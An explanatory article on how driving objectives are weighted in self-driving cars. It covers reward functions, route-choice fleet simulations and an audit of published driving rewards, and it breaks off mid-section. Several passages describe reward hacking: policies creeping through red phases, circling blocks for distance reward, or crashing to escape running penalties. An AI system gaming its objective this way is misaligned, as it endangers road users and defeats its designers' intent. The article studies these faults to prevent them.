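# Conflicting objectives in self-driving cars: how payoffs for distance, speed and waiting shape driving

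## How a driving objective is written and optimised

Engineers either train a self-driving car's software on recorded or simulated driving or give it a way to compare possible paths. Both methods need numbers that express how good a stretch of driving is. These usually measure distance covered, speed, time spent standing still, collisions, breaches of traffic law, and how hard the car brakes and turns. On a busy road, these aims often conflict. A car that refuses to wait will eventually pull out in front of somebody, but it can avoid all risk only by staying parked. Whoever writes the objective has to decide how much each measure counts relative to the others, and a modest error in these weights can produce driving that nobody wanted.

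### Policy, reward and return

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error. At each time step, perhaps ten times a second, the car observes a state (its own speed, the lane, the vehicles around it), and a rule called the policy turns that state into an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The policy is usually a neural network. A reward function then gives the step a number, r. Engineers who prefer to talk about cost use the same formula with its sign reversed. The return, G, adds up the rewards of the whole drive:

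G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the many ways traffic might unfold.

The choice of γ strongly affects how much later rewards count. At ten steps a second with γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward a minute away counts for about 0.24%. A collision penalty of 10 that lies a minute ahead therefore counts for only 0.024 now. But a small penalty of 0.1 on every step, continued without end, adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, as much as an immediate collision.

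*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80% relied on methods that learn directly from experience, without first building a model of how the world responds. In actor-critic methods, which are common, a second network learns to forecast the return from any state. After each step, the program takes the reward just received, adds the discounted forecast for the new state and subtracts the forecast for the old one. If the old forecast was 5.0, the reward is 0.3, the new forecast is 5.2 and γ = 0.99, the result is 0.3 + 5.148 − 5.0 = 0.448. This is positive, meaning the action did better than forecast, so the update makes it more likely next time. The designers' intentions affect the policy only through the reward, r.

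A reward function can be very short. The one in highway-env's *Rewards*, the documentation page of a small open-source highway simulator, has two terms:

R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

The car's reward rises as its speed v approaches the maximum, and falls by b if it crashes. The maintainers leave out any reward for keeping a safe gap because they expect a policy to learn to keep one anyway, since the car in front might brake at any moment. They also forbid negative rewards, because a policy that is penalised at every step and finds no good way forward can get a higher return by crashing, which ends the episode, than by carrying on. With the penalty of 0.1 a step, for example, waiting forever returns −10, so crashing immediately gives a higher return if the crash penalty is smaller than 10.

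Speed in this formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no standard definition of progress in the driving literature. Some researchers give a reward only on arrival. That matches the goal closely, but it gives the learner almost no guidance during the thousands of steps before, so others reward distance travelled or current speed at each step. Some penalise every step, or a speed of zero.

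Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that designers think will help learning, and its form matters. Suppose a car gains a point for each kilometre by which its remaining route shrinks and loses a point for each kilometre by which it grows. Ignoring discounting, a 400 m lap around a block then earns nothing overall. If the car instead earns a point for each kilometre driven, each lap earns 0.4 points. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that many published progress terms reward a car even for driving away from its destination, and they recommend measuring distance along the route instead.

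Safety terms vary as much. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape in a car park gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Another version that Abouelazm and colleagues describe multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is speed, so the penalty for a crash at 20 m/s is about four times that for one at 10 m/s. Researchers who want a warning before impact penalise a short time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course.

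### Training rewards, planner costs and release metrics

An objective can enter a driving system as a reward during training, as a cost function that the car computes while it drives, or as a score that engineers use to choose between software versions. A company may use all three at once and define the same term with a different formula in each.

NVIDIA publishes a complete training reward in a developer guide to Alpamayo, its open collection of driving models and simulation tools. The reward multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results. Progress has a weight of 1, any collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from a reference path −0.01. If the other terms are ignored, a manoeuvre that gains one unit of progress raises the expected reward as long as its chance of ending in a collision is below 10%. The formula is not evidence of what any fleet on the road uses. NVIDIA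 offers it as a simple starting point, to which developers should add terms for the failures they observe.

A planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, using a cost function that it evaluates while the car is moving. Drew Bagnell of Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, said that its software proposes a broad set of trajectories, gives each a cost, follows the best one, and repeats the process many times per second. As Bagnell explained in *AI Alignment* (2024), Aurora learns the cost mainly from expert human driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that makes the drivers' choices most probable. The balance between, say, speed and smoothness therefore comes from the drivers' habits rather than an engineer's guess. Aurora adds fixed rules for rare events such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where recordings are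 scarce and even expert drivers may react badly. One rule is that the truck must not avoid an expected collision by causing a new one.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, has tried a related division of labour. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner in which a search procedure finds a set of safe candidate trajectories and a learned scoring function picks the most human-like. The scoring function cannot pick a trajectory outside that set, however human-like.

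Release metrics affect driving more slowly. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes large suites of test cases, built partly from clips recorded by customers' cars, which engineers use to track improvements and catch regressions. A score on such tests can shape the driving without changing any of the network's weights. If engineers test twenty candidate versions and ship the one with the highest score, they select for whatever raised that score, including luck and gaps in the tests.

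### What companies disclose about deployed fleets

Waymo runs a robotaxi service and reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its fullest public account of training is *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The driving model practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards or penalties for its actions, and a separate model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), engineers tuned the Critic to catch safety and traffic-law problems, rough progress through turns and uncomfortable braking. Neither account lists the reward terms or their weights. Inside the car, another AI-based system checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop when one fails. For major software changes, new cities and new vehicles, Waymo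 also applies twelve acceptance criteria, introduced in its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

Tesla's disclosures are more scattered. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about FSD's conflicts with the UN regulation on driver assistance, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. This is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded driving. Tesla says that collision avoidance, safe distances and smoothness emerge from this learning, and that the trajectory comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization".

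Tesla uses explicit rewards as well as imitation. The June 2026 release notes, which survive in a third-party copy, Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage and "adding rewards for better proactive safety" in the handling of small animals. Tesla has not published the formula that contains these rewards. In version 15, released to a first group of customers in November 2026, navigation at the start and end of a trip learns from the fleet's route preferences, according to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

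The headline figure for that version is a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), an article on the car site paultan.org, notes that Tesla has not said what counts as a critical intervention or what the baseline is. The collision figures in the same article show how much a baseline can matter. Tesla reports about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, which is nine times its figure for the average US driver but only three times its figure for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these numbers.

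Hu (2025) wrote in *Technical Speaking* that Motional ranks trajectories by safety, comfort and human-likeness, and that its reinforcement learning explicitly rewards safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how the driver-assistance company comma.ai trained a driving policy on human driving data, in a simulator that responds to the policy's actions, without hand-coded driving rules. The researchers tested the policy in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

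None of these accounts lists a reward for distance or speed, or a penalty for standing still. Such terms may well exist, since rewarding only safety and comfort would do little to make a car set off. But anyone who attributes a robotaxi's impatient driving at a junction to a "waiting penalty" is inferring the penalty from the behaviour.

### Measuring distance, speed and stationary time

Distance, speed and waiting have to be defined before anyone can weigh them, and the definitions are incomplete. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, is a useful example because its rules are public. According to its *TripInfo* page, SUMO records each vehicle's route length in metres and travel time in seconds. Dividing the length by the time gives the mean speed, including stops.

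SUMO defines waiting time as the time a vehicle spends at or below 0.1 m/s, excluding planned stops, which it records separately. A vehicle's total stationary time is therefore roughly its waiting time plus its planned stop time. SUMO also measures time loss, which is all the time a vehicle loses by driving below its ideal speed, including waiting time.

Because of the threshold, a car that creeps forward at 0.2 m/s through a 60-second red phase covers 12 m and records no waiting, although it loses almost the full minute. SUMO counts time spent queuing to enter the road network as departure delay, not as part of the trip's duration. By default, it writes a record only when a vehicle arrives, so cars still stuck when the simulation ends are left out of the averages unless the user switches on an option for unfinished trips. A comparison of two policies can therefore miss the worst delays.

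### Four routes and a weighted sum

Suppose a car can choose among four routes to the same address, and its designers score them by this cost, where lower is better:

cost = 1.2 × km + 0.01 × stationary seconds − 0.1 × mean speed in km/h

| Route | Distance | Stationary | Total time | Mean speed | Cost | Cost with stationary weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 km | 150 s | 630 s | 22.9 km/h | 4.01 | 5.51 |
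| B | 9 km | 60 s | 600 s | 54.0 km/h | 6.00 | 6.60 |
| C | 6 km | 0 s | 675 s | 32.0 km/h | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D | 5 km | 100 s | 550 s | 32.7 km/h | 3.73 | 4.73 |

Route A is the shortest, B has the highest mean speed and C involves no waiting. D is best on none of these measures, but it arrives first and has the lowest cost under these weights, at 3.73 (6.00 for distance plus 1.00 for standing still minus 3.27 for speed).

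Suppose passengers complain about red lights, and an engineer doubles the weight on stationary time from 0.01 to 0.02. C then scores highest. The car no longer stands still, but the passengers reach their destination 125 seconds later. Any weight above about 0.0127, an increase of just over a quarter, would have the same effect. Average waiting time would fall to zero, so the engineer would see no sign of trouble in that metric.

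The three metrics overlap, which is part of the difficulty. Stationary time counts directly in the objective and again by lowering mean speed. Distance is penalised at 1.2 per km but also rewarded, because it is the numerator of mean speed. As a result, the effective weights differ from the written ones.

When reward terms are added without explicit weights, the influence of each term still depends on its units. Changing a speed term from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies its influence by 3.6. Most of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add their reward terms this way. Others set weights by hand, for which the reviewers found no intuitive guidelines, or learn them from expert driving, which requires a lot of computing and varied data.

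### The Pareto front, products and rankings

The four routes can be compared without choosing weights by checking which are on the Pareto front. A route is on the front if no other route is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. All four are on the front when judged by distance, stationary time and mean speed, so switching from one to another improves at least one metric and worsens at least one other. A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a route on the front, and changing the weights can change which route it selects.

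Some points on the front are not optimal under any set of weights. Suppose the example drops mean speed and keeps only distance and stationary time, with weights p per kilometre and q per second. B is no longer on the front, because C is shorter and has less waiting. D is still on it, because A has more waiting and C is longer. D is 1 km longer than A and saves 50 s of waiting, so it beats A only if p is less than 50q. It beats C only if p is more than 100q. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, so tuning them can never select D, even though it is the route that arrives first.

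The reason is visible on a plot of stationary time against distance, with a straight line joining A to C. Halfway along, at 5 km, the line is at 75 s. D is also at 5 km but at 100 s, which is worse. Under any weighted sum, the midpoint's score is the average of the scores of A and C. D scores worse than the midpoint, so at least one of A and C always scores better than D. A weighted sum therefore never selects a compromise that sits in such a dent in the front, even when a passenger would prefer it to either extreme.

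Multiplying metrics curves the contours, which can let the objective select a route in the dent. If each route is scored by (10 − km)^3.5 × (200 − stationary seconds), where higher is better, D comes first with about 27,950, ahead of A with 26,450 and C with 25,600. The result depends heavily on the exponent and the arbitrary constants 10 and 200, so a product still needs tuning. A factor of zero makes the whole product zero, which designers often want for collisions but which works badly for waiting. If the cost were kilometres times stationary seconds, C would have the lowest possible cost, zero, and so would a 60 km detour that never stopped.

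Instead of setting an exchange rate between metrics, the designer can rank them by importance. A lower-ranked metric then decides only between options that tie on all the higher ones. There are no ties among the four routes, so the top-ranked metric alone decides. Ranking distance first selects A, speed first selects B, and stationary time first selects C, so no ranking selects D. A rule with a threshold can select D, for example by choosing the shortest route with at most 120 s of standing still. One driving system in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues ranks correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort in this way, each with a threshold set by hand. The later discussion of designs meant to reduce the conflict covers more flexible rankings of rules, as well as weights that adjust to the situation.

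### Real trade-offs and bad proxies

These methods help only when the conflict lies in what the passenger wants, rather than in how it is measured. For a passenger who cares only about arriving early, the conflict between mean speed and waiting comes from the measures. Total time already includes the seconds at red lights, so measuring arrival time directly removes the conflict, and D is best. A passenger who gets carsick in stop-and-go traffic wants both an early arrival and a ride without stops, and no better measurement will give him both. He has to decide whether avoiding 100 seconds at a standstill is worth arriving 125 seconds later.

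Safety and progress conflict in this second way. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, but it has to move to get anywhere. Careful measurement can show how much risk comes with a given gain in time, but people still have to choose whether to accept it.

A bad proxy causes harm when an optimiser acts on it. For example, a car might use the original cost formula to choose between two routes for a short trip with no stops. The street route is 3 km long and takes 240 s, at 45 km/h. The ring road is 5 km long and takes 250 s, at 72 km/h. The street's cost is 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9 and the ring road's is 6.0 − 7.2 = −1.2, so the car takes the ring road because its cost is lower. It drives further and arrives later, without saving any waiting, because the extra bonus for mean speed outweighs the penalty for the extra distance.

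Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective through behaviour its designers did not intend. Examples would be a policy that creeps through red phases to avoid recording any waiting, circles a block to collect the reward for distance, or crashes early to escape a running penalty. This requires no cunning, because training raises the probability of whatever brought a higher return, including exploiting a loophole. Mis-weighting is a different fault with a different remedy. When C wins after the engineer's change, the car is following the new weight, and a better weight would correct its behaviour. No positive weight on waiting would stop the car creeping at 0.2 m/s, since the measured waiting stays at zero.

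The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Among ordinary drivers, a high mean speed may be a fair sign of a quick trip, because people take fast roads when those roads save time. A planner that maximises mean speed takes fast roads whether or not they save time, so a high mean speed is no longer a good sign of a quick trip.

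The law can also apply to the people supervising the car. According to Tessie's copy of the release notes, the June 2026 update shows Tesla owners how far they have travelled without intervening, along with their longest streak. A driver who wants to keep a long streak has a reason to avoid braking, so the distance between interventions could grow even if the car's driving stayed the same.

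## Distance, travel time and other drivers in route choice

A self-driving car usually has a navigation layer that searches a map for a route and a driving policy that follows it. The two can have different objectives. Navigation software may minimise predicted travel time, while the policy's training reward depends on progress along whatever route it receives. If the route runs through a jam, the policy can drive it faultlessly and still deliver the passenger late. A better driving reward would not help, because the navigation layer chose the route before the car set off.

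Minimising distance does not account for speed limits, congestion or priority at junctions. Minimising waiting does not account for the length of the detour, as the four-route example showed. Minimising travel time is closer to what most passengers want, but it leaves out awkward turns, rough surfaces and extra distance. None of these objectives includes the delay that the car causes to everyone else. A route may even involve little waiting because it follows priority roads, where drivers on the side roads have to wait for the car to pass.

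### Preferences inferred from chosen routes

Google has measured how often people take the quickest route. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared the routes predicted by several objectives with recorded trips, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Worldwide, the route with the shortest predicted travel time matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%.

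The researchers then learned the objective from the trips themselves using inverse reinforcement learning, which Aurora also uses to learn its planner's cost function from expert drivers. Every road segment has a reward of zero or less, which depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and surface. The largest model also has a separate adjustable term for each segment, and has 360 million parameters. Training compares each real trip with the routes the model predicts from its current rewards, then raises the reward of segments the driver used more than predicted and lowers the reward of those used less. Training used about 110 million trips.

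Most of the computing goes into evaluating the alternatives a driver might have taken. Barnes and colleagues weighed many alternatives for the first ten steps away from the recorded route, then assumed the driver would follow the single best path. Their method trained 70% faster than an older one that weighs every path to the end, and it was slightly more accurate.

The learned rewards matched 49.6% of car trips worldwide, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters, which were tested in fewer regions, the gain was about 24%. Little of the improvement came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best inverse method by less than half a percent. Some of it came from correcting for errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned penalties favoured a long, narrow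 detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to favour it.

Half of the trips remained unmatched. The data are also partly circular, because they came from people who were using Google's navigation at the time, so some of the recorded "preferences" were presumably Google's own suggestions. Barnes and colleagues expected the model to learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

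Because the rewards are assigned to road segments and not to particular trips, Google can compute them once, store them and run a fast route search for each request. The company applied the resulting policy in Google Maps. Tesla has since used a related idea in version 15 of its driver-assistance software, but it is unclear from the release notes whether Tesla infers a reward from its fleet's routes, as Google did, or copies popular routes.

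A reward inferred from drivers' route choices doesn't account for the delay drivers cause each other. A driver experiences his own travel time but not the delay he adds to other people's trips, so recorded routes don't show how much weight to give that delay.

### Fleets that learn their own routes

Most recent simulations of this problem come from one group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so they do not independently confirm each other. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used in several of them, which connects reinforcement learning to the SUMO traffic simulator. Simulated human drivers make the same commute every day until their route choices settle. Automated cars then replace some of these drivers, keeping their departure times and destinations, and learn which of a few routes to take. The selfish reward for each car is the negative of its own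 travel time.

Even with only two roads to choose from, drivers can end up with longer trips than necessary. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 cars choosing between a shorter road that must give way and a slightly longer road with priority. The average trip lasted 53.1 seconds when everyone took the shorter road and 65.9 seconds when everyone took the longer one. Yet no driver on the longer road could gain by switching alone, because a lone car on the shorter road would have to wait for the traffic with priority.

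Starting from the good state, a single automated car soon learned to stay on the shorter road. When ten cars learned at once, they often failed to do so, because each car's best choice kept changing as the others experimented. Only two of the seven learning algorithms settled on the shorter road, and only after long training. With the other five, the average trip for all traffic took between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds, which is worse than if everyone had taken the longer road.

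How the reward is defined matters, as well as how the cars learn. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replaced 377 of them with automated cars. The study tested six rewards, and the table shows the change in average travel time for four of them. Negative values mean shorter trips.

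| Objective of each automated car | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social: shorten its own trip and the average trip, weighted equally | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: shorten the average trip | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The altruistic cars aimed only to shorten the average trip, but they made it 7% longer, probably because a single car hardly affects the average. With 400 cars, a route choice that saves the others 40 seconds in total shortens the average trip by a tenth of a second. That effect is hard to detect because the random choices of hundreds of other cars change the average much more.

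All the cars in Csömör learned separately. In the earlier *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) studied a centrally coordinated fleet choosing between two roads. They found that human drivers could benefit or lose systematically, depending on the fleet's strategy.

### Charging a car for the delay it causes

The marginal-cost reward isolates one car's effect on the others. It adapts an old proposal from transport economics, a toll equal to the delay that a driver imposes on everyone else. For automated car i, the reward is

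rᵢ = −eᵢ − β × mᵢ

mᵢ = sum over every other car j of (eⱼ with car i on the road − eⱼ without it)

Here e is a car's travel time, m is the marginal cost and β is the weight on the delay to others. With β = 0, the reward is selfish. To find m for car i, the program simulates the day with all the cars, then simulates it again without car i, keeping everyone else on the same routes.

Suppose a car can take a priority road in 60 seconds, delaying other drivers by 30 seconds in total, or a side road in 65 seconds, delaying them by 10. A car that minimizes only its own travel time takes the priority road. If it also counts each second of delay to others as β seconds of its own, the total is 60 + 30β for the priority road and 65 + 10β for the side road, so the car switches to the side road once β exceeds 0.25. The switch adds 5 seconds to the passenger's trip and saves the other drivers 20 seconds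 in total.

At β = 1, the weighted times for the two roads are 90 and 75, which equal the seconds the car adds to total travel time on each road. A higher weight can lead the car to choose a route that makes total travel time longer. If there were also a quiet detour that took 90 seconds and delayed nobody, a car with β = 3 would choose it, because the side road's weighted time would be 65 + 30 = 95. Total travel time would then be 15 seconds longer than if the car had used the side road.

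Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, measured values of this kind on the network with 22 cars. In one run, an automated car that had left earlier delayed a car on the shorter road by 21 seconds, and one that had left later but had priority at the junction delayed it by 9.6 seconds. With one of the learning algorithms, adding the charge cut the average trip from 64.1 to 59.2 seconds for automated cars and from 70.3 to 51.7 seconds for human drivers. On this network the best road for each car is also the best for everyone, so the cars gave up nothing and the charge only helped them learn to use that road.

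The same researchers also tested the network of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals differ, with 10 automated cars among 111. The charge reduced total travel time across the whole system by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500. The automated cars together saved about 7 seconds, nearly all of it on one car's trip.

### Larger fleets in Ingolstadt and Provins

Early tests with a larger share of automated cars gave discouraging results. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) used *URB*, a benchmark of 29 real road networks, to simulate traffic in the French towns of Saint-Arnoult and Provins and the German city of Ingolstadt, with 40% of the cars automated. They trained four algorithms for 6,000 simulated days. Only one produced shorter travel times than before automation, and only in two of three runs in Saint-Arnoult. Human drivers' trips became longer in every case. Sending each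 automated car down the route that would be fastest on an empty road, which requires no learning, gave those cars shorter trips than any of the four algorithms in all three places.

Learned routing did better in the group's latest study. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) trained a different algorithm for 10,000 simulated days in Ingolstadt (1,035 cars) and Provins (523 cars). Each car had four possible routes. With 40% of Ingolstadt's cars automated, average travel times changed from their pre-automation levels as follows:

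| Reward | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | −3.7% | +1.7% | −0.5% |
| Marginal cost, β = 0.1 | −3.8% | +1.1% | −0.9% |
| Marginal cost, β = 0.2 | about −2.5% | about +1.0% | about −0.4% |

The selfish fleet made traffic as a whole slightly faster, but part of its gain came from slowing human drivers. On a trip of about four minutes, roughly the Ingolstadt average, human drivers lost around 4 seconds and the automated cars gained around 9. A small charge reduced the human drivers' loss to under 3 seconds.

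That relief is about three times the standard deviation across the three repeated runs, so it is probably real. Psarou and colleagues also report that the automated cars benefit from the charge, and that the pattern holds in Provins and at other fleet sizes. But in Ingolstadt, the automated cars' extra gain is 0.05 percentage points with a standard deviation of about 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement for all traffic is about as large as its standard deviation.

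Raising β to 0.5 in Ingolstadt increased travel times for automated cars and for traffic as a whole. This is unexpected because a single car choosing a route through fixed traffic cannot increase total travel time at any β up to 1. The increase probably occurs because about 400 cars learn at once, each from a penalty that is noisy because it adds up small changes in a thousand other trips.

Calculating the charge also takes a lot of computing, because it requires one extra simulation per automated car per day, or more than four million over the training period. To reduce this, the researchers tried charging only the cars whose route choices seemed to affect total travel time most. Charging the top 40% kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and needed about 40% fewer extra simulations.

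When only the top 10% of cars were charged, their trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the uncharged automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. An owner of a charged car would therefore benefit from switching the charge off, so a fleet operator or regulator would have to keep it on.

### From simulated commuters to real fleets

The human drivers in the Ingolstadt and Provins runs stopped learning when the automated cars arrived. Real drivers would react, and such reactions had a large effect in the two-road experiment. When Psarou and colleagues let human drivers switch roads there, the two algorithms that had previously worked ended with average trips of 70.1 and 72.3 seconds. In Csömör, where human drivers kept learning, their losses under the selfish reward stayed below 1%. Both networks are small, so these results don't establish which outcome a city should expect.

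The simulated trips are also far more regular than real ones. Each car leaves at the same time every day for the same destination and chooses its route once, before departure, whereas real navigation software can change the route on the way. Each trip has only four route options, while the number of feasible routes in a real network can reach 10⁴⁰. To isolate the effect of route choice, Akman and colleagues gave automated cars and human drivers the same driving model in their benchmark. Their results therefore leave out any delay from automated cars hesitating at junctions and any time saved by their driving more smoothly. They also modelled a single fleet, although competing companies might each route their cars at the others' expense.

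Ten thousand days of commuting is more than 27 years, so a fleet would have to do most of its learning in a simulator, with all these simplifications. The marginal-cost charge is also hard to measure, because nobody can rerun a real rush hour with one car removed. An operator would have to use a traffic model to estimate the delay each car causes, and any errors in the model would carry over into the reward. None of the company accounts described earlier mentions such a charge.

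## An audit of nineteen published reward studies

Companies disclose almost nothing about the formulas that shape their cars' driving, but academic researchers usually publish theirs, so anyone can work out what they reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Four of the five researchers worked for Bosch, the car-parts supplier, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their article in 2023. The researchers judged only the reward functions, not the training algorithms, because a better algorithm only makes a car better at pursuing a flawed objective.

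### The sample and the eight checks

The sample contains every paper on the subject that Knox and colleagues could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, plus some from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip, so they got the missing details from the other papers' authors. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten simulated tasks. For the other nine tasks, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a drive that ends in a crash.

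The audit applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

1. Unsafe reward shaping: the reward includes advice on how to drive, with no guarantee that the advice leaves the best policy unchanged.
2. Preference orderings: the reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to people.
3. Indifference points: the reward accepts more risk than people would.
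4. Learnable loopholes: a trained policy has a bad habit that raises its return.
5. Missing attributes: an outcome that matters has no term.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy drove well.
8. Incomplete specification: the publication leaves out details such as the discount factor or the time limit.

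### Rewards for driving habits

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking and for increasing their distance from other vehicles. They penalised them for changing lanes, straying from the lane centre, steering anything but straight and having the turn signal on. Most of these rewards and penalties usually encourage good driving, but in some situations they discourage it. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

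Habits such as staying in the lane centre are proxies, while fuel cost and collisions are outcomes. If fuel and collisions both have the right weights, a car that accepts more of one to reduce the other makes the drive better overall. A car that gives up safety or time to stay in the lane centre raises its return but makes the drive worse.

Some kinds of shaping don't change which policies are best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this is true when designers assign a value to every state and reward the car for the change in value at each step, suitably discounted. The earlier reward for shortening the remaining route follows this pattern.

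Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, and eight of them used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind, and only two acknowledged the shaping. One of these two teams had trained a policy for a racing video game, and admitted that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward held them to the middle of the track. Most of the eight papers did not report returns, so it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor training or from a reward that penalized them too little.

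### A crash halfway against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes the higher return.

One of the seven comes from *CARLA* (2017), the paper in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the simulator. At each step, the reward is:

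r = metres of progress + 0.05 × Δv − 0.00002 × Δc − 2 × Δs − 2 × Δo

Here Δ means the change since the previous step, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. Suppose a car crashes at 60 km/h, 500 m into a 1 km trip, after swerving fully into the opposite lane. It earns 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for the lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The damage penalty equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. The car's return is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

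That penalty assumes that damage runs from 0 to 1, which is how Knox and colleagues read the formula. The 2017 paper gives no range, and CARLA's documentation describes damage as a running total that grows in proportion to the impulse of each impact. If damage is a running total, the penalty would be larger, but probably not large enough to make the crash score worse than staying parked, which would take damage of about 25 million. A 1,500 kg car that crashes to a stop from 60 km/h loses about 25,000 kg·m/s of momentum, which would give a penalty of half a point. If the simulator measured length in centimetres, the penalty would be 50 points, still only a tenth of the reward for progress.

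The table gives the estimated returns for all nine reward functions. The units differ between functions, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, rewarded for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, rewarded for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
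| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Turn at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

For the crowd, the article reports a crash return of −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value fits the rest of the calculation. Excluding the racing game, to which real-world safety standards need not apply, six of the eight reward functions for ordinary driving fail.

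All nine functions give the highest return to a completed trip, so none makes crashing the best outcome. A car that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of its route, and in most of these functions that loss deters crashing far more than the collision penalty does. In the function with a target speed, the penalty is 1, which a car earns back in a tenth of a second of correct driving. The fault matters for a policy that cannot yet drive without crashing, because under these seven functions it gets a higher return by setting out than by staying parked, however often it crashes halfway.

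The prospect of losing progress deters a car from colliding only if a collision ends the trip, as Knox and colleagues assumed for the CARLA reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let cars continue after a collision in their tests. If they also did so in training, a car that could still drive after a collision would lose almost nothing.

The policy that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with this reward drove badly. On their hardest task, in the town where it had trained, it completed 7% of trips, compared with 83% for a policy trained by imitation. It hit another car every 0.58 km on average and a fixed object every 0.42 km. It hit pedestrians much less often, about once every 18 km. The researchers thought a large penalty for hitting pedestrians might explain this, but the formula they printed has only one damage term, with no extra weight for pedestrians. The reward may have contributed to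 the poor driving, but the researchers also had little chance to tune the training and did not use the data augmentation that helped the imitation policy.

### Computing an indifference point

Two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. The indifference point is the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

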